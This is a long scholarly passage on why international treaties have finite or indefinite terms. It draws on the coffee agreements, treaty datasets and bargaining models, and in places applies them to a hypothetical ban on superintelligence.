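Koremenos's main example of repeated finite terms is the series of International Coffee Agreements that began in 1962. *The International Coffee Agreement* (Bilder 1963), written by a State Department lawyer who belonged to the American delegation, describes how the first one came about. A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear fruit and then produces for 25 to 40 years, so growers who plant during a boom keep harvesting through the slump that follows. High prices after the Second World War led to heavy planting, especially in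 Central Africa. The wholesale price of coffee fell from about 79 cents a pound in 1954 to less than 35 cents by 1962.

Coffee exporters first tried short agreements among themselves. Seven Latin American countries signed one in 1957, and fifteen signed another in 1958. A wider agreement followed in 1959 with a one-year term, which its members extended a year at a time. The 1962 agreement had a five-year term and brought in the importing countries. Exporters accepted quotas, and importers promised to turn away members' coffee that arrived without a certificate of origin.

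Delegates from 58 countries negotiated the agreement in New York in the summer of 1962, and the conference nearly failed over how to divide the quotas. The large established producers wanted quotas based on available supply and historical market shares, with no later renegotiation. The African producers, who were gaining ground in the world market, wanted quotas based on potential production, with shares that would move as demand for different kinds of coffee changed. With two days left, the chairman warned that he would adjourn the conference indefinitely, and the main participants reached a bargain early the next morning. Each country's share would generally stay fixed for three years, after which the members would re-examine it. A country that suffered serious damage in the meantime could seek a waiver or withdraw quickly.

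In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos argued that the exporters could not have settled this dispute without a finite term. The quotas also determined voting weights, so an indefinite treaty would have locked in both Brazil's sales and its influence. With a limited term, the African states could accept a poor share for a few years and bargain again once they were producing more. The members redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the total export quota fell from 39.2 per cent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent under the 1983 one.

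Bilder's account suggests another reason for the five-year term. The United Nations sponsored the conference, and since 1947 its guidelines had limited commodity agreements to five years, with a review at least every three. The coffee agreement's term and its date for re-examining shares match those figures, so the negotiators probably didn't work out the best length for coffee, which the formula assumes they did. Koremenos's argument survives in a weaker form, because the exporters still fought over whether their shares would be open to change, and the UN may have had unstable commodity markets in mind when it wrote the guidelines. But Bilder judged that the compromise generally favoured the Latin American preference for rigid shares. The African states also had the right to withdraw, so the case can't show that they would have refused a longer treaty with the same right.

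Coffee also differs from the simple model in that renegotiation moved the division of gains further from where it started, rather than restoring it. *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) uses coffee to illustrate a related theory, in which shocks change the states' relative bargaining power. As African output grew, the old shares matched less and less closely what each exporter could have sold without a treaty. Renegotiation gave the growing exporters a reason to stay by increasing their shares at Brazil's expense.

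Brazil had a good reason to accept a smaller share. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimated that the agreement raised the price of coffee 75 per cent above what it would have been if the exporters had competed. At that price, a 30.8 per cent share of the market earns more than a 39.2 per cent share would at the competitive price, unless the quotas reduce total sales by more than about 27 per cent. Jarvis, in *The Rise and Decline of Rent-Seeking Activity in the Brazilian Coffee Sector*, notes that Brazil had encouraged efforts to create the agreement.

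### Why the United States joined

Igami estimated the transfer from consumers to exporting countries at about $12 billion a year. The United States bought half of the world's coffee imports, so American drinkers paid much of it. The Eisenhower administration had generally opposed commodity agreements, but in March 1961 President Kennedy announced that the United States was ready to consider them case by case. Koremenos attributes the change to the Cold War. American officials feared that unstable coffee prices would bring down Latin American economies, and were willing to set aside free-market principles for a time to keep those countries on their side.

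The Senate Finance Committee also gave commercial reasons for the agreement. It said that exporters with steadier economies could buy more American goods, and that the agreement would let importers press producers to release stocks during a shortage. The American coffee industry probably didn't drive the policy. Krasner (1973), in *Business Government Relations*, found that the agreement did not benefit the industry, although Congress would not have approved it without support from some large roasters. Foli (1995), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, quotes the industry's trade association as advising that "free and unrestricted trade in coffee" best served consumers and the industry.

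Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would have refused an agreement of indefinite duration. Her explanation is plausible, but it involves a different uncertainty from the one that divided the exporters. The American government had little doubt about who would pay the higher coffee prices, but it could not know how long the political benefit would justify them. A finite term let it stop paying them without having to withdraw.

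### Durable treaties and durable cooperation

Koremenos made her argument about coffee in reply to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had compared American treaties, which need the Senate's consent, with executive agreements, which do not. He found that treaties stay longer on the government's list of agreements in force, and concluded that they signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos objected that this method treats an agreement that ends on schedule as if it had failed. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on sales of surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the list of goods and their total value as conditions changed. Each agreement was short, but the trade continued. She thinks researchers should measure how long the cooperation lasts rather than how long each agreement does.

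Koremenos also argued that a longer commitment doesn't necessarily require more of states. The international convention against racial discrimination has no end date, but she argued that the coffee agreements probably required larger changes in government behavior. A state may find it easy to sign an indefinite treaty that requires little change.

Koremenos argues, contrary to the conventional wisdom about states binding themselves, that a finite term can make a promise more credible. No court can reliably force a state to keep its word, so a promise is credible only if the state will still want to keep it when circumstances change. In *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016), she identified uncertainty as a major reason why states break agreements. In her account, the 1962 coffee agreement held because every member had an interest in complying for as long as it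 lasted. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of the same book, she calls a finite term necessary for agreement when uncertainty about the consequences is high.

The illustration above shows how the mechanism might work when change is fast and talks are cheap. Suppose a state breaks the treaty as soon as its gain falls 4 below what it expected when it signed. If the shocks follow a random walk, the chance that a particular state breaks the treaty is about 5 per cent in a four-year term and 41 per cent in a 24-year treaty. With six four-year terms in a row and the division reset each time, the chance over 24 years is about 24 per cent.

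That calculation assumes that all five renegotiations succeed. If each has one chance in twenty of failing, the chance of a breakdown over the 24 years goes back up to about 41 per cent, and the short terms have no advantage. A renegotiation did fail under the Sugar Agreement of 1958, whose quotas covered only the first three years of its five-year term. The members did not agree on new quotas, and the old ones lapsed in 1961.

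Short terms don't stop cheating either. Some members of the earlier coffee agreement exceeded their quotas even though they had committed for only a year at a time. Bilder blamed vague definitions of which exports counted and weak policing, since the importing countries had not joined. The 1962 agreement addressed the weak policing with certificates and import controls, so any compliance that followed can't be attributed to the finite term alone.

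### What happened when the quotas ended

The coffee quotas lapsed in 1989, which Koremenos counts as a success. Prices had risen and steadied, Latin American economies had diversified and the United States had won the Cold War, so the members no longer needed a cartel. She compares the agreements to a course of treatment that a patient stops after recovering.

This describes the American side better than the exporters'. The United States had achieved its strategic aim and could let the agreement end, but exporters that depended on coffee prices still had the problem the quotas had contained. Igami found that the end of the agreement accounted for four-fifths of the subsequent fall in prices, and the exporters lost a transfer worth billions of dollars a year.

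Other explanations treat the ending as a failure. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, found that the agreement had adapted to changing conditions but eventually failed because some countries stayed outside it and its members had conflicting aims. The World Bank attributes the collapse to Viet Nam's emergence as a major exporter. It also reports that similar agreements on sugar, tin, cocoa and natural rubber had all collapsed by 1999. Renegotiation can change members' shares, but it can't restrain a producer that hasn't joined, and higher prices encourage outsiders to plant more.

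Governments still cooperate over coffee through the International Coffee Organization, but the old treaties' limits on exports have not survived. Under a new agreement, the organisation's members, who account for 93 per cent of world production, are to share a vision and promote joint action, according to an announcement carried by StoneX, a commodities broker. Koremenos's distinction is most useful when later treaties keep the first one's central restraint, as the coffee agreements did until 1989. During that period, each renewal required the consent of countries that could end the quotas simply by failing to agree on new ones.

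## What samples of treaties show about finite terms

Koremenos illustrated her theory with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the coffee agreements, but two chosen cases can't show how often uncertainty leads states to want an end date. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) reviewed a somewhat wider set of eight case studies, on subjects ranging from aviation markets to the treatment of prisoners of war. Of its sixteen conjectures, the one linking flexibility to uncertainty about the state of the world did best, with five case studies supporting it and none contradicting it.

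However, the contributors had discussed only the conjectures that seemed relevant to their cases. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledged that where a study did not discuss a conjecture, states might have faced the problem without adopting the predicted design. The five successes therefore show that uncertainty sometimes leads to flexibility. To find out how regularly it does, researchers need a sample of treaties chosen without regard to whether they fit the conjecture.

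### Drawing and coding a random sample

Koremenos took her sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, which publishes the agreements that states register with the UN and contained more than 50,000 by 2009. She explained in a working paper that year that she listed the agreements under selected subject headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, and put each list in random order. She then worked through the lists and discarded agreements that did not meet her criteria, such as those between a state and an international organisation, those too vague for anyone to tell whether a party was complying, and those that merely carried out another treaty.

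Students trained for nine months before coding the texts. They answered more than 500 questions about each agreement, including whether it had an end date, a withdrawal clause or an escape clause. At least two students coded each agreement, and on average they disagreed on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions. A separate team judged which problems the states were trying to solve. This separation matters because a coder who has just read an expiry clause might more readily judge that the states faced uncertainty.

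The coders could read an end date in a treaty's text, but they had to infer uncertainty from the circumstances. In 1974 Denmark and Sweden agreed to protect the Öresund, the sound between them, from pollution. The coders found that the two governments did not know how much pollution there was or how much the water could take, and that the answers would affect what each had to spend. In 1973 France and Mauritius signed a treaty protecting investments. Mauritius depended on sugar, had a fast-growing population and was ethnically divided, so the coders judged that neither side could foresee how the arrangement would develop. The negotiators of most treaties left no record of such worries, so the coders had to rely on research into the countries and the subject.

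### The 2005 test

In 2005, Koremenos tested her theory on 145 treaties from 1925 to 1986. She used a probit model to estimate how the probability that a treaty had a finite term changed with each factor while the others stayed the same. The results supported all three of her predictions about uncertainty, risk aversion and the burden of a finite term.

According to Koremenos, to rate a treaty as highly uncertain, the coders had to argue either that later shocks could substantially change the division of gains or that there was great uncertainty about how the agreement would work in practice. The first kind of uncertainty describes the coffee market, and the second is closer to her account of the NPT. Because the measure combines the two, the test can't show whether states wanted a single trial period or a series of short terms.

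In the same test, uncertainty did not predict whether a treaty had a withdrawal clause or an escape clause. This counts against the conjecture that uncertainty increases flexibility of every kind. It fits better with Koremenos's position in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, that the various flexibility clauses solve different problems and are not substitutes. But a sample of 145 treaties could easily miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't establish that uncertain states are indifferent to exit rights.

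### How common finite terms are

The dataset later grew to 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, more than two-thirds of them from the last three decades of the twentieth century. The typical agreement in it has a finite term and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Koremenos reported that over 80 per cent of economic agreements set an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. In her reply to Nyarko, Koremenos wrote that 60 per cent of the agreements faced high uncertainty about the world.

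These figures describe agreements, and one cooperative relationship can produce several. Under Koremenos's counting rules, an agreement that the parties extend counts once, while a renegotiated agreement counts as a new one. Suppose Norland and Maravia protect their cod through four successive five-year treaties, and two of their neighbours do the same through a single indefinite treaty. Only one of the two relationships uses finite terms, but four of the five treaties have them. This probably partly explains the high rate for economic agreements, since commodity agreements and sales of surplus crops were often renegotiated.

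The overall share of treaties with finite terms also depends on the mix of subjects in the sample. In the 2009 version of the dataset, 71 of the 145 agreements were economic and only 25 concerned security. A government considering a ban on a dangerous technology would learn little from the fact that most treaties in such a sample expire.

### What the uncertainty measure captures

Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed the data from the 2005 test. They report that Koremenos rated uncertainty by issue area, so treaties on the same subject received the same rating whatever their circumstances. Security treaties were rated as low-uncertainty.

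If that is right, the 2005 result could reflect any difference between issue areas that affects how long treaties last. One candidate is custom, such as the UN's five-year limit on commodity agreements or the ten-year initial term of most bilateral investment treaties. Negotiators who copied the usual term for their subject would produce a correlation between uncertain subjects and finite terms even if they never thought about uncertainty. Koremenos could answer that the customs themselves arose because these subjects are uncertain, which is plausible for commodities. The test would then be evidence of why a custom began, but much weaker evidence of how negotiators settle the length of a particular treaty.

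The exact coding is hard to pin down. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, describes the 2005 study as rating environmental agreements on pollution abatement as highly uncertain, which suggests that the ratings followed narrower subjects than the four main issue areas. By 2009 Koremenos was reporting judgements made agreement by agreement, and these look very different for security:

| Issue area | Agreements | Uncertainty about the world | Uncertainty about behaviour | Distribution problem |
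|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 71 | 80% | 1% | 14% |
| Environment | 25 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Human rights | 24 | 43% | 52% | 67% |
| Security | 25 | 68% | 8% | 32% |

Under this coding, 17 of the 25 security agreements faced uncertainty about the world, a higher share than among environmental or human rights agreements. The change matters because an indefinite security treaty supports the theory if the coders call its subject predictable, but counts against the theory if they call the subject uncertain.

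A ban on superintelligence would resemble an arms control treaty more than a coffee agreement. If the 2005 test treated security as predictable, it included no security treaties classed as uncertain, so its main result can't show that states uncertain about weapons prefer finite terms. Koremenos reports that tests on the larger dataset also strongly support her hypothesis, but those tests pool security with other subjects, so a strong pattern among economic agreements could hide a weak one among arms control treaties. A separate test on the 2009 security agreements would compare 17 uncertain ones with only eight others.

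Even then, "security" is a loose category. Koremenos notes that many of the security agreements in her sample carried out the Mutual Security Act, an American foreign-aid law of 1951. An agreement to supply a friendly government with equipment has little in common with a promise by rivals to give up a weapon. This mix may explain why the coders found uncertainty about behaviour in only 8 per cent of security agreements, although fear of secret cheating is a familiar obstacle to arms control. The larger dataset includes almost all the major arms control agreements, so researchers could study them separately, but they would have few cases.

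### Partners with a history

Copelovitch and Putnam objected mainly that Koremenos had treated each agreement as if its parties had never dealt with each other before. States often negotiate with partners they already have treaties with, and that experience may affect the terms they want. Copelovitch and Putnam took 101 bilateral treaties from her data, added information on the parties' existing and prior agreements, and estimated the models again.

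Copelovitch and Putnam found that pairs of states with more prior agreements were more likely to set a time limit, but less likely to include an exit clause or to let a third party settle disputes. Plausibly, states with a good record together expect to renew a treaty when it expires, so an end date puts less at risk. They may also see less need for a way to leave early.

Prior agreements also changed the effect of uncertainty. Between states that had no earlier agreement, uncertainty had no significant effect on whether a treaty had a time limit. This fits poorly with the learning model, in which a trial term is most useful to states that know least about how an agreement will divide the gains, because new partners would seem to know less about this than old ones. One possible explanation is that an end date is valuable only if the parties expect the second negotiation to go well, and new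 partners have no grounds for expecting that.

Both findings warrant caution. Short treaties can create a long history between partners. By the last of their four farm-sales agreements, the United States and Taiwan had three prior agreements because the earlier ones had been short. Some of the link between past treaties and time limits may therefore exist because time limits lead to more treaties. The second finding rests only on those of the 101 treaties that were between new partners, and a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance in a group that small.

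The reanalysis also covers only treaties between two states. A superintelligence ban would need many parties, some with long treaty histories and others with almost none. The results don't show which relationship would matter most. Still, they weaken the argument that uncertainty alone would lead governments to ask for an end date in a first agreement.

### Why American executive agreements expire sooner

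Nyarko and Koremenos's dispute over durability raises the same problem of how else short and long agreements differ. Nyarko found that treaties outlast executive agreements, even after controlling for the subject, the partner country, the president in office and the degree of divided government. Koremenos replied that Nyarko had not controlled for how long the parties meant each agreement to last.

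She checked this on the 76 agreements in her dataset that the United States had joined. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to involve high uncertainty about the world and to have a finite term. The differences were too large to plausibly be due to chance. She suggested that governments may choose executive agreements partly because they are easier to amend or replace, which would suit them to uncertain subjects.

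These figures don't show that uncertainty caused the short terms. Many American executive agreements carried out a single law on surplus farm produce, which Congress had originally meant to last for three years, so those agreements may have been short because the law was temporary. Koremenos also noted that executive agreements are much more often bilateral, while treaties are more often multilateral. Renegotiating is easier with one partner than with forty, so the short terms could also result from the smaller number of parties.

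### Proposals that never became treaties

All these comparisons leave out negotiations that failed. The UN publishes the treaties that states conclude, and Koremenos's dataset relies on agreements that entered into force. If a government left the talks because its partners insisted on an indefinite term, neither the proposal nor the refusal would appear in the data.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that a sample contains 100 treaties on highly uncertain subjects, of which 75 have an end date and 25 do not. Two quite different histories could lie behind these numbers:

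- There were 100 negotiations and all of them succeeded. Many began with a proposal for an indefinite treaty, but the governments compromised on a finite term in 75 cases.
- There were 150 negotiations. In half of them the governments sought a finite term, and all 75 succeeded. In the other half they sought an indefinite term and would accept nothing else, and only 25 succeeded.

Both histories produce the same sample, but they have different implications for anyone proposing an open-ended ban. In the first, such a proposal tends to lead to a treaty with a shorter term. In the second, it leads to no treaty two times out of three. Koremenos's learning model also allows for a third possibility, that uncertainty was so great in some negotiations that the governments refused any kind of agreement. The subjects most like superintelligence may therefore be the least likely to appear in the sample.

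In her 2016 book, Koremenos accepted that selection effects might be a problem for a dataset of this kind, and she devoted an appendix to them. As *(Re)discovering the continent* explains, one of her examples is how more than fifty years of failed cooperation between the United States and Cuba affects data drawn from agreements in force. Such a relationship leaves few treaties to sample. Whether their absence distorts the findings on duration depends on why cooperation failed. If the two governments were too hostile to make any deal, leaving them out need not bias a comparison of finite and indefinite terms. Leaving them out would bias the comparison if talks failed because of the proposed length of the treaty.

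There is some evidence that longer terms make treaties harder to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate, but that comparison, too, covers only negotiations that eventually succeeded.

The selection problem most affects Koremenos's claim that a finite term is necessary for agreement when uncertainty is high. Her statistical test supports only the weaker claim that treaties made under high uncertainty are more often finite. To show that a finite term is necessary, she would need evidence from negotiation records that states reject indefinite treaties under high uncertainty. The NPT is her best case, but nobody can be sure that Italy and West Germany would have refused to sign an unlimited treaty.

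### What negotiators were trying to achieve

Thompson's study of the climate negotiations shows what such records can add. He argues that researchers on rational design too often establish that an issue is uncertain, observe that the resulting institution is flexible and conclude that the uncertainty caused the flexibility. He cites the political scientist John Duffield, a critic of the programme, who noted that nearly every issue involves some uncertainty, so a researcher who looks for it will find it. Flexibility is almost as easy to find. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that 96 per cent of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have some form of it.

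This objection applies less to Koremenos's statistical work than to the case studies. She set a threshold for high uncertainty and looked separately at end dates, which many treaties lack. But the threshold depends on the coders' judgement, and the disagreement over security shows how much that judgement can affect the results.

Thompson reasoned that if uncertainty leads governments to want flexibility, they would treat uncertainty as an obstacle, consider flexibility as the remedy and bargain over its form. He looked for these signs in meeting summaries, national proposals and interviews with participants, covering 1995 to 2001.

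The evidence fits the theory fairly well up to December 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. Officials did not know how severe warming would be, which regions it would hurt or what it would cost to limit emissions. American and British advisers recommended flexible arrangements for that reason, and every delegation that submitted a proposal asked for reviews based on the latest science. The protocol set emissions targets for a five-year period, so governments could negotiate new targets for the next period. It also let them choose how to meet the targets, for example by cutting emissions at home, paying for projects abroad or buying credits from other countries.

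Governments made the arrangement still more flexible at meetings in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, but Thompson found that their motive had changed. By then they had a clearer idea of what compliance would cost, and those facing the highest costs wanted easier terms. The United States had withdrawn in March 2001, and the protocol could not take effect without most of the other large emitters. Russia threatened not to ratify and won an increase in its allowance for carbon absorbed by managed forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes a year. Concessions of this kind reduced the average cut in emissions from 5.2 per cent to about 2 per cent. A researcher who compared only uncertainty and outcomes would miss the change in motive and count the 2001 terms as further support for the view that uncertainty leads to flexibility.

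Some governments also used uncertainty as a bargaining tactic. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for more time to gather information before negotiations began, while an alliance of small island states objected to the delay. Oil exporters stressed the unknowns more as a binding treaty came closer. A government that says the future is too unclear for it to accept a permanent commitment may mean it, or it may dislike the commitment and expect to still dislike it in ten years. An end date would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

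The climate treaties are also evidence against the claim that uncertain states need an end date. Neither the 1992 climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol has one. The protocol instead has fixed-term targets, regular reviews and a right to leave on a year's notice. Thompson proposed that the best form of flexibility depends on who is uncertain. If all states face the same unknowns, they need to be able to change the agreement itself, but if some face more uncertainty than others, states need room to adjust their own conduct while the agreement stays in place. He drew this distinction from one case, so it remains a hypothesis, but it could explain why uncertainty leads to an expiry clause in some treaties and not in others.

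### Whether states use their end dates

The theory assumes that states learn how a treaty affects them and then bargain again. Bilateral investment treaties, which protect one country's investors in the other, are a good test of this assumption. There are nearly 3,000 of them, and almost all become open to withdrawal or renegotiation after an initial term. Many let an investor take the host government to international arbitration. Governments often signed these treaties in the 1990s without working out what the broad wording would require of them, and arbitration rulings later clarified these obligations.

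By 2010 governments had renegotiated 177 investment treaties. Governments that had recently faced claims from investors were more likely to renegotiate. A statistical model covering 2,043 of the treaties predicts that governments will renegotiate about 15 per cent within thirty years if neither party has faced a claim, and about 25 per cent if the parties have faced at least three in the previous three years. The number of claims worldwide did not have this effect, so governments seem to have learned mainly from their own disputes. South Africa, for example, reconsidered its treaties after European investors challenged its rules on black ownership in mining, even though the case ended in a settlement.

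This is good evidence that experience leads states to reopen a bargain, but weaker evidence that they need an end date to do it, because about a quarter of the renegotiations took place in a treaty's first nine years, before the usual ten-year term was over. Joining the European Union and a change in a government's political orientation also made renegotiation more likely. Most treaties stayed as they were. Even when the parties had faced several claims, at least three-quarters of treaties were predicted to go thirty years without renegotiation.

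Some governments that disliked what they learned chose to leave their treaties. States unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties between 1995 and 2021. India ended 75 of them, after announcing that it would terminate or renegotiate more than 50 of its treaties. When a treaty's initial term ended, a dissatisfied government could try to renegotiate it or lawfully withdraw.

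## How the length of a treaty affects whether states can agree on it

A treaty's length affects whether governments sign it. In Koremenos's insurance theory, an end date makes signing easier because each state risks less. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives another reason why short agreements should be easier to reach, which is that states bargain harder over terms that will last longer. Other scholars argue instead that states agree more readily on rules meant to last, because they can't tell whom the rules will favour.

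### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Many scholars in the 1980s modelled cooperation between states as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each state does best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. When the game continues over many rounds, fear of later retaliation can deter them from cheating. These scholars therefore expected cooperation to be easiest when states care a great deal about their future dealings, a condition they called a long shadow of the future.

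Fearon objected that this account leaves out a step. There are many ways to write an arms or trade treaty, and states have to choose one before they can enforce it. His model has two phases:

1. In the bargaining phase, two states choose between two possible agreements. Both would rather have either one than nothing, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives way, and in the meantime neither gets the benefits of cooperation.
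2. In the enforcement phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreement they chose. If either catches the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

A state that cheats gains only until its partner notices, and then loses the benefits of cooperation for ever. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce if the states value the future highly and can detect violations quickly. But states that value the future highly also hold out longer for better terms, because they will enjoy those terms for years and mind waiting less. Similarly, Fearon found that states agree sooner on average when the gains from cooperation will last for a shorter time.

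### A dispute over patrol boats

Suppose Norland and Maravia both know the cod ban will bring each of them 10 million a year. Patrol boats to enforce it cost 4 million a year, and each government wants the other to pay. The one that pays will net 6 million a year and the other 10 million. Until one agrees to pay, the trawling continues and neither gets anything.

A government that holds out for another year forgoes the 6 million it could have had by agreeing to pay. If the other side gives way first, the government that held out saves 4 million a year for as long as the agreement lasts. In Fearon's model, neither government knows when the other will concede. Each knows only the odds, which settle where conceding now and waiting a little longer are equally attractive. The average wait is then the value of that saving over the life of the agreement, divided by the 12 million a year that the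 two states together lose by waiting.

The table applies this rule to agreements of different lengths. It assumes that both governments discount the future at 5 per cent a year and hold out in the same way each time an agreement expires. The illustration is simplified and does not come from Fearon's article.

| Length of agreement | Present value of not paying for the boats | Average wait for agreement |
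|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18 million | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 31 million | 2.6 years |
| 25 years | 57 million | 4.8 years |
| Indefinite | 80 million | 6.7 years |

With a five-year term, the ban begins about five years earlier than with an indefinite one. But each expiry leads to a new standoff, during which the trawlers return. Counting all the later standoffs, each government's expected gain in every row is 120 million in present value, the same as if it agreed at the outset to pay for the boats forever. A short term therefore saves time overall only if renewals go more smoothly than the first negotiation. They might if the ban stays in force during the talks, or if the first division of costs becomes customary. But if governments expect the first division to last, they have reason to fight over it almost as hard as over a permanent one.

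In Fearon's model, the standoff can be short. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the equilibrium with the most delay, the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. In other equilibria, one side may give way at once.

Norland and Maravia could also split the bill. Fearon allowed only two possible deals, and he acknowledged that in bargaining models where states can propose any division and know each other's payoffs, they typically agree immediately. States can still delay if neither knows how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can then hold out to show that its own need is not urgent. In Fearon's example of this kind, which again has only two possible deals, the average wait is about 11 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and about 22 years at 5 per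 cent. Theorists disagree about how far this result applies when many deals are possible.

### Standoffs over arms and trade

Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War arms race. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He concluded that the United States had bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon took this as the reasoning of a government holding out for better terms.

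The example can be interpreted in other ways. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred the arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If he is right, there was no shared gain to bargain over. The Soviet Union also refused to admit inspectors, so many agreements would have been hard to enforce. The talks that led to the first strategic arms agreement in 1972 are better evidence. By then both sides could monitor missiles by satellite, and the main obstacles were which missiles to count and which side would concede on missile defences.

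World trade talks have often stalled in a similar way. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. By contrast, governments usually agree quickly on short-lived tasks, such as jointly intervening to steady a currency.

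Fearon presented these comparisons as preliminary. He had no good way to measure how much leaders discount the future, and he noted that technical complexity, scientific disputes and domestic politics also prolong talks. He also warned that governments rarely bargain seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable. Studies of actual negotiations miss most of these cases, so they may make bargaining look like a bigger obstacle than enforcement.

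In negotiations among many states, one that holds out also risks being excluded. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act slowed in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own. This threat works only against a state the others can do without. A ban on superintelligence would be of little use without the United States or China, so neither would have much reason to fear exclusion.

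The best length for a treaty can also depend on how many states join. A policy brief on climate treaties from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that a lasting commitment is best if every country signs, but that a small group does better with a short treaty, because others may join when the next one is negotiated. According to the brief, this could also attract more members, since a country that stays out may leave the rest with a short treaty instead of a lasting one. The brief favours commitments that continue indefinitely unless all the signatories accept changes. If talks failed, the old treaty would then stay in force, so nobody could gain by threatening to let it expire.

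### Do indefinite treaties take longer to negotiate?

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff tested Fearon's prediction in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, using a random sample of agreements from different issue areas. Most researchers on rational design study why states choose an end date, but these three studied how an end date affects the talks. Agreements with no finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for some other reason. The researchers concluded that negotiators can shorten the talks by including an end date, or accept a longer delay in return for a potentially more durable agreement.

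The difference is large, but hard negotiations could lead to indefinite treaties. If forty governments need three years to agree on a text, they will not want to repeat the process every five years. Koremenos's theory likewise predicts fewer finite terms when renegotiation is difficult. The subject of a treaty also matters, because economic agreements are the most likely to have an end date, and governments can agree quickly on some of them, such as another sale of surplus wheat.

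Uncertainty would bias the comparison the other way. Koremenos found that treaties on uncertain subjects more often have finite terms. If uncertainty also makes talks harder, it would slow negotiations over finite treaties more than others, and the true effect of an end date could be greater than the twofold difference. Which bias is larger depends on the mix of treaties in the sample.

Research on trade agreements supports the idea that difficult content slows talks. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) examined 198 trade negotiations after 1990. Democracies generally finished sooner than autocracies, perhaps because an approaching election works like a deadline. But democratic leaders became reluctant when at least 19 per cent of an agreement's provisions went beyond their existing commitments. The hardest subjects for them were services, investment, intellectual property and product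 standards. A demanding treaty may therefore take a long time to negotiate whether or not it has an end date.

Lechner and Wüthrich also argued that flexibility takes time to negotiate. In the talks on the North American Free Trade Agreement, Canada insisted on keeping the right to screen large foreign investments, and standoffs over such exceptions lasted into the final hours. Negotiators can probably settle an expiry date faster than a list of exceptions, so the finding on finite terms may not apply to other kinds of flexibility.

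They also found that countries were less likely to begin talks if their earlier trade agreements followed very different models. Among countries that did begin talks, these differences had no clear effect on how long the talks lasted. Comparisons of negotiating times may therefore leave out the pairs of states that would find it hardest to agree, as samples of treaties do.

### The veil of uncertainty

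In Fearon's model, each state knows which agreement it prefers. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people choosing long-lasting rules often don't know which rules would serve them best. The more general a rule is and the longer it will last, the harder it is for people to predict whether it will help or hurt them. Brennan and Buchanan called this a veil of uncertainty. Card players who settle the rules before the deal, for example, don't know which rules will suit their hands, so they have reason to choose fair ones. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements in 1989, arguing that governments find it easier to create common rules when they can't foresee how the rules will affect them.

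In the original cod example, one country would gain 50 million a year and the other would lose 30 million, but nobody knew which. Suppose the two governments agree before the ban begins that the winner will pay the loser 40 million a year. Each is then certain to gain 10 million, and neither has a reason to hold out, because neither knows whether it will pay or be paid. If they wait until the fish have settled, the winner will know it has won and may offer much less. On this view, a trial term makes the final bargain harder to reach because it postpones the bargaining until each country knows whether it has won or lost.

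Koremenos starts from the premise that states can't easily write a contract that covers every outcome. Norland and Maravia can measure fish, but governments may not know what to measure for a new technology. A sharing rule also requires the winner to keep paying. If states can write and enforce such a rule, uncertainty about who will win favours a lasting treaty. Otherwise, each state has to accept the risk of losing, and whether they sign depends on how averse they are to risk, how similar their prospects are and how large the common gain is.

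The table shows what an indefinite ban without a sharing rule would be worth to each government. In three of its rows, a loss of one million counts as much as a gain of two million, as in the original example.

| Case | Norland's chance of getting the fish | Winner's gain | Loser's loss | Yearly value to Norland | Yearly value to Maravia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 50 | 30 | −5 | −5 |
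| No aversion to risk | 50% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Larger common gain | 50% | 90 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Larger gain, unequal chances | 80% | 90 | 30 | 60 | −30 |

In the original example, both governments refuse to sign. They would accept the ban if they didn't mind risk, or if the common gain were large enough to outweigh their fear of losing. Fearon similarly noted that very risk-averse states might prefer no agreement to any division of the gains if they were uncertain how an agreement would affect their relative position. In the last row, Maravia can see that it will probably lose, so it refuses unless Norland compensates it. They would then have to bargain over how much, and Norland would have a reason to hold out.

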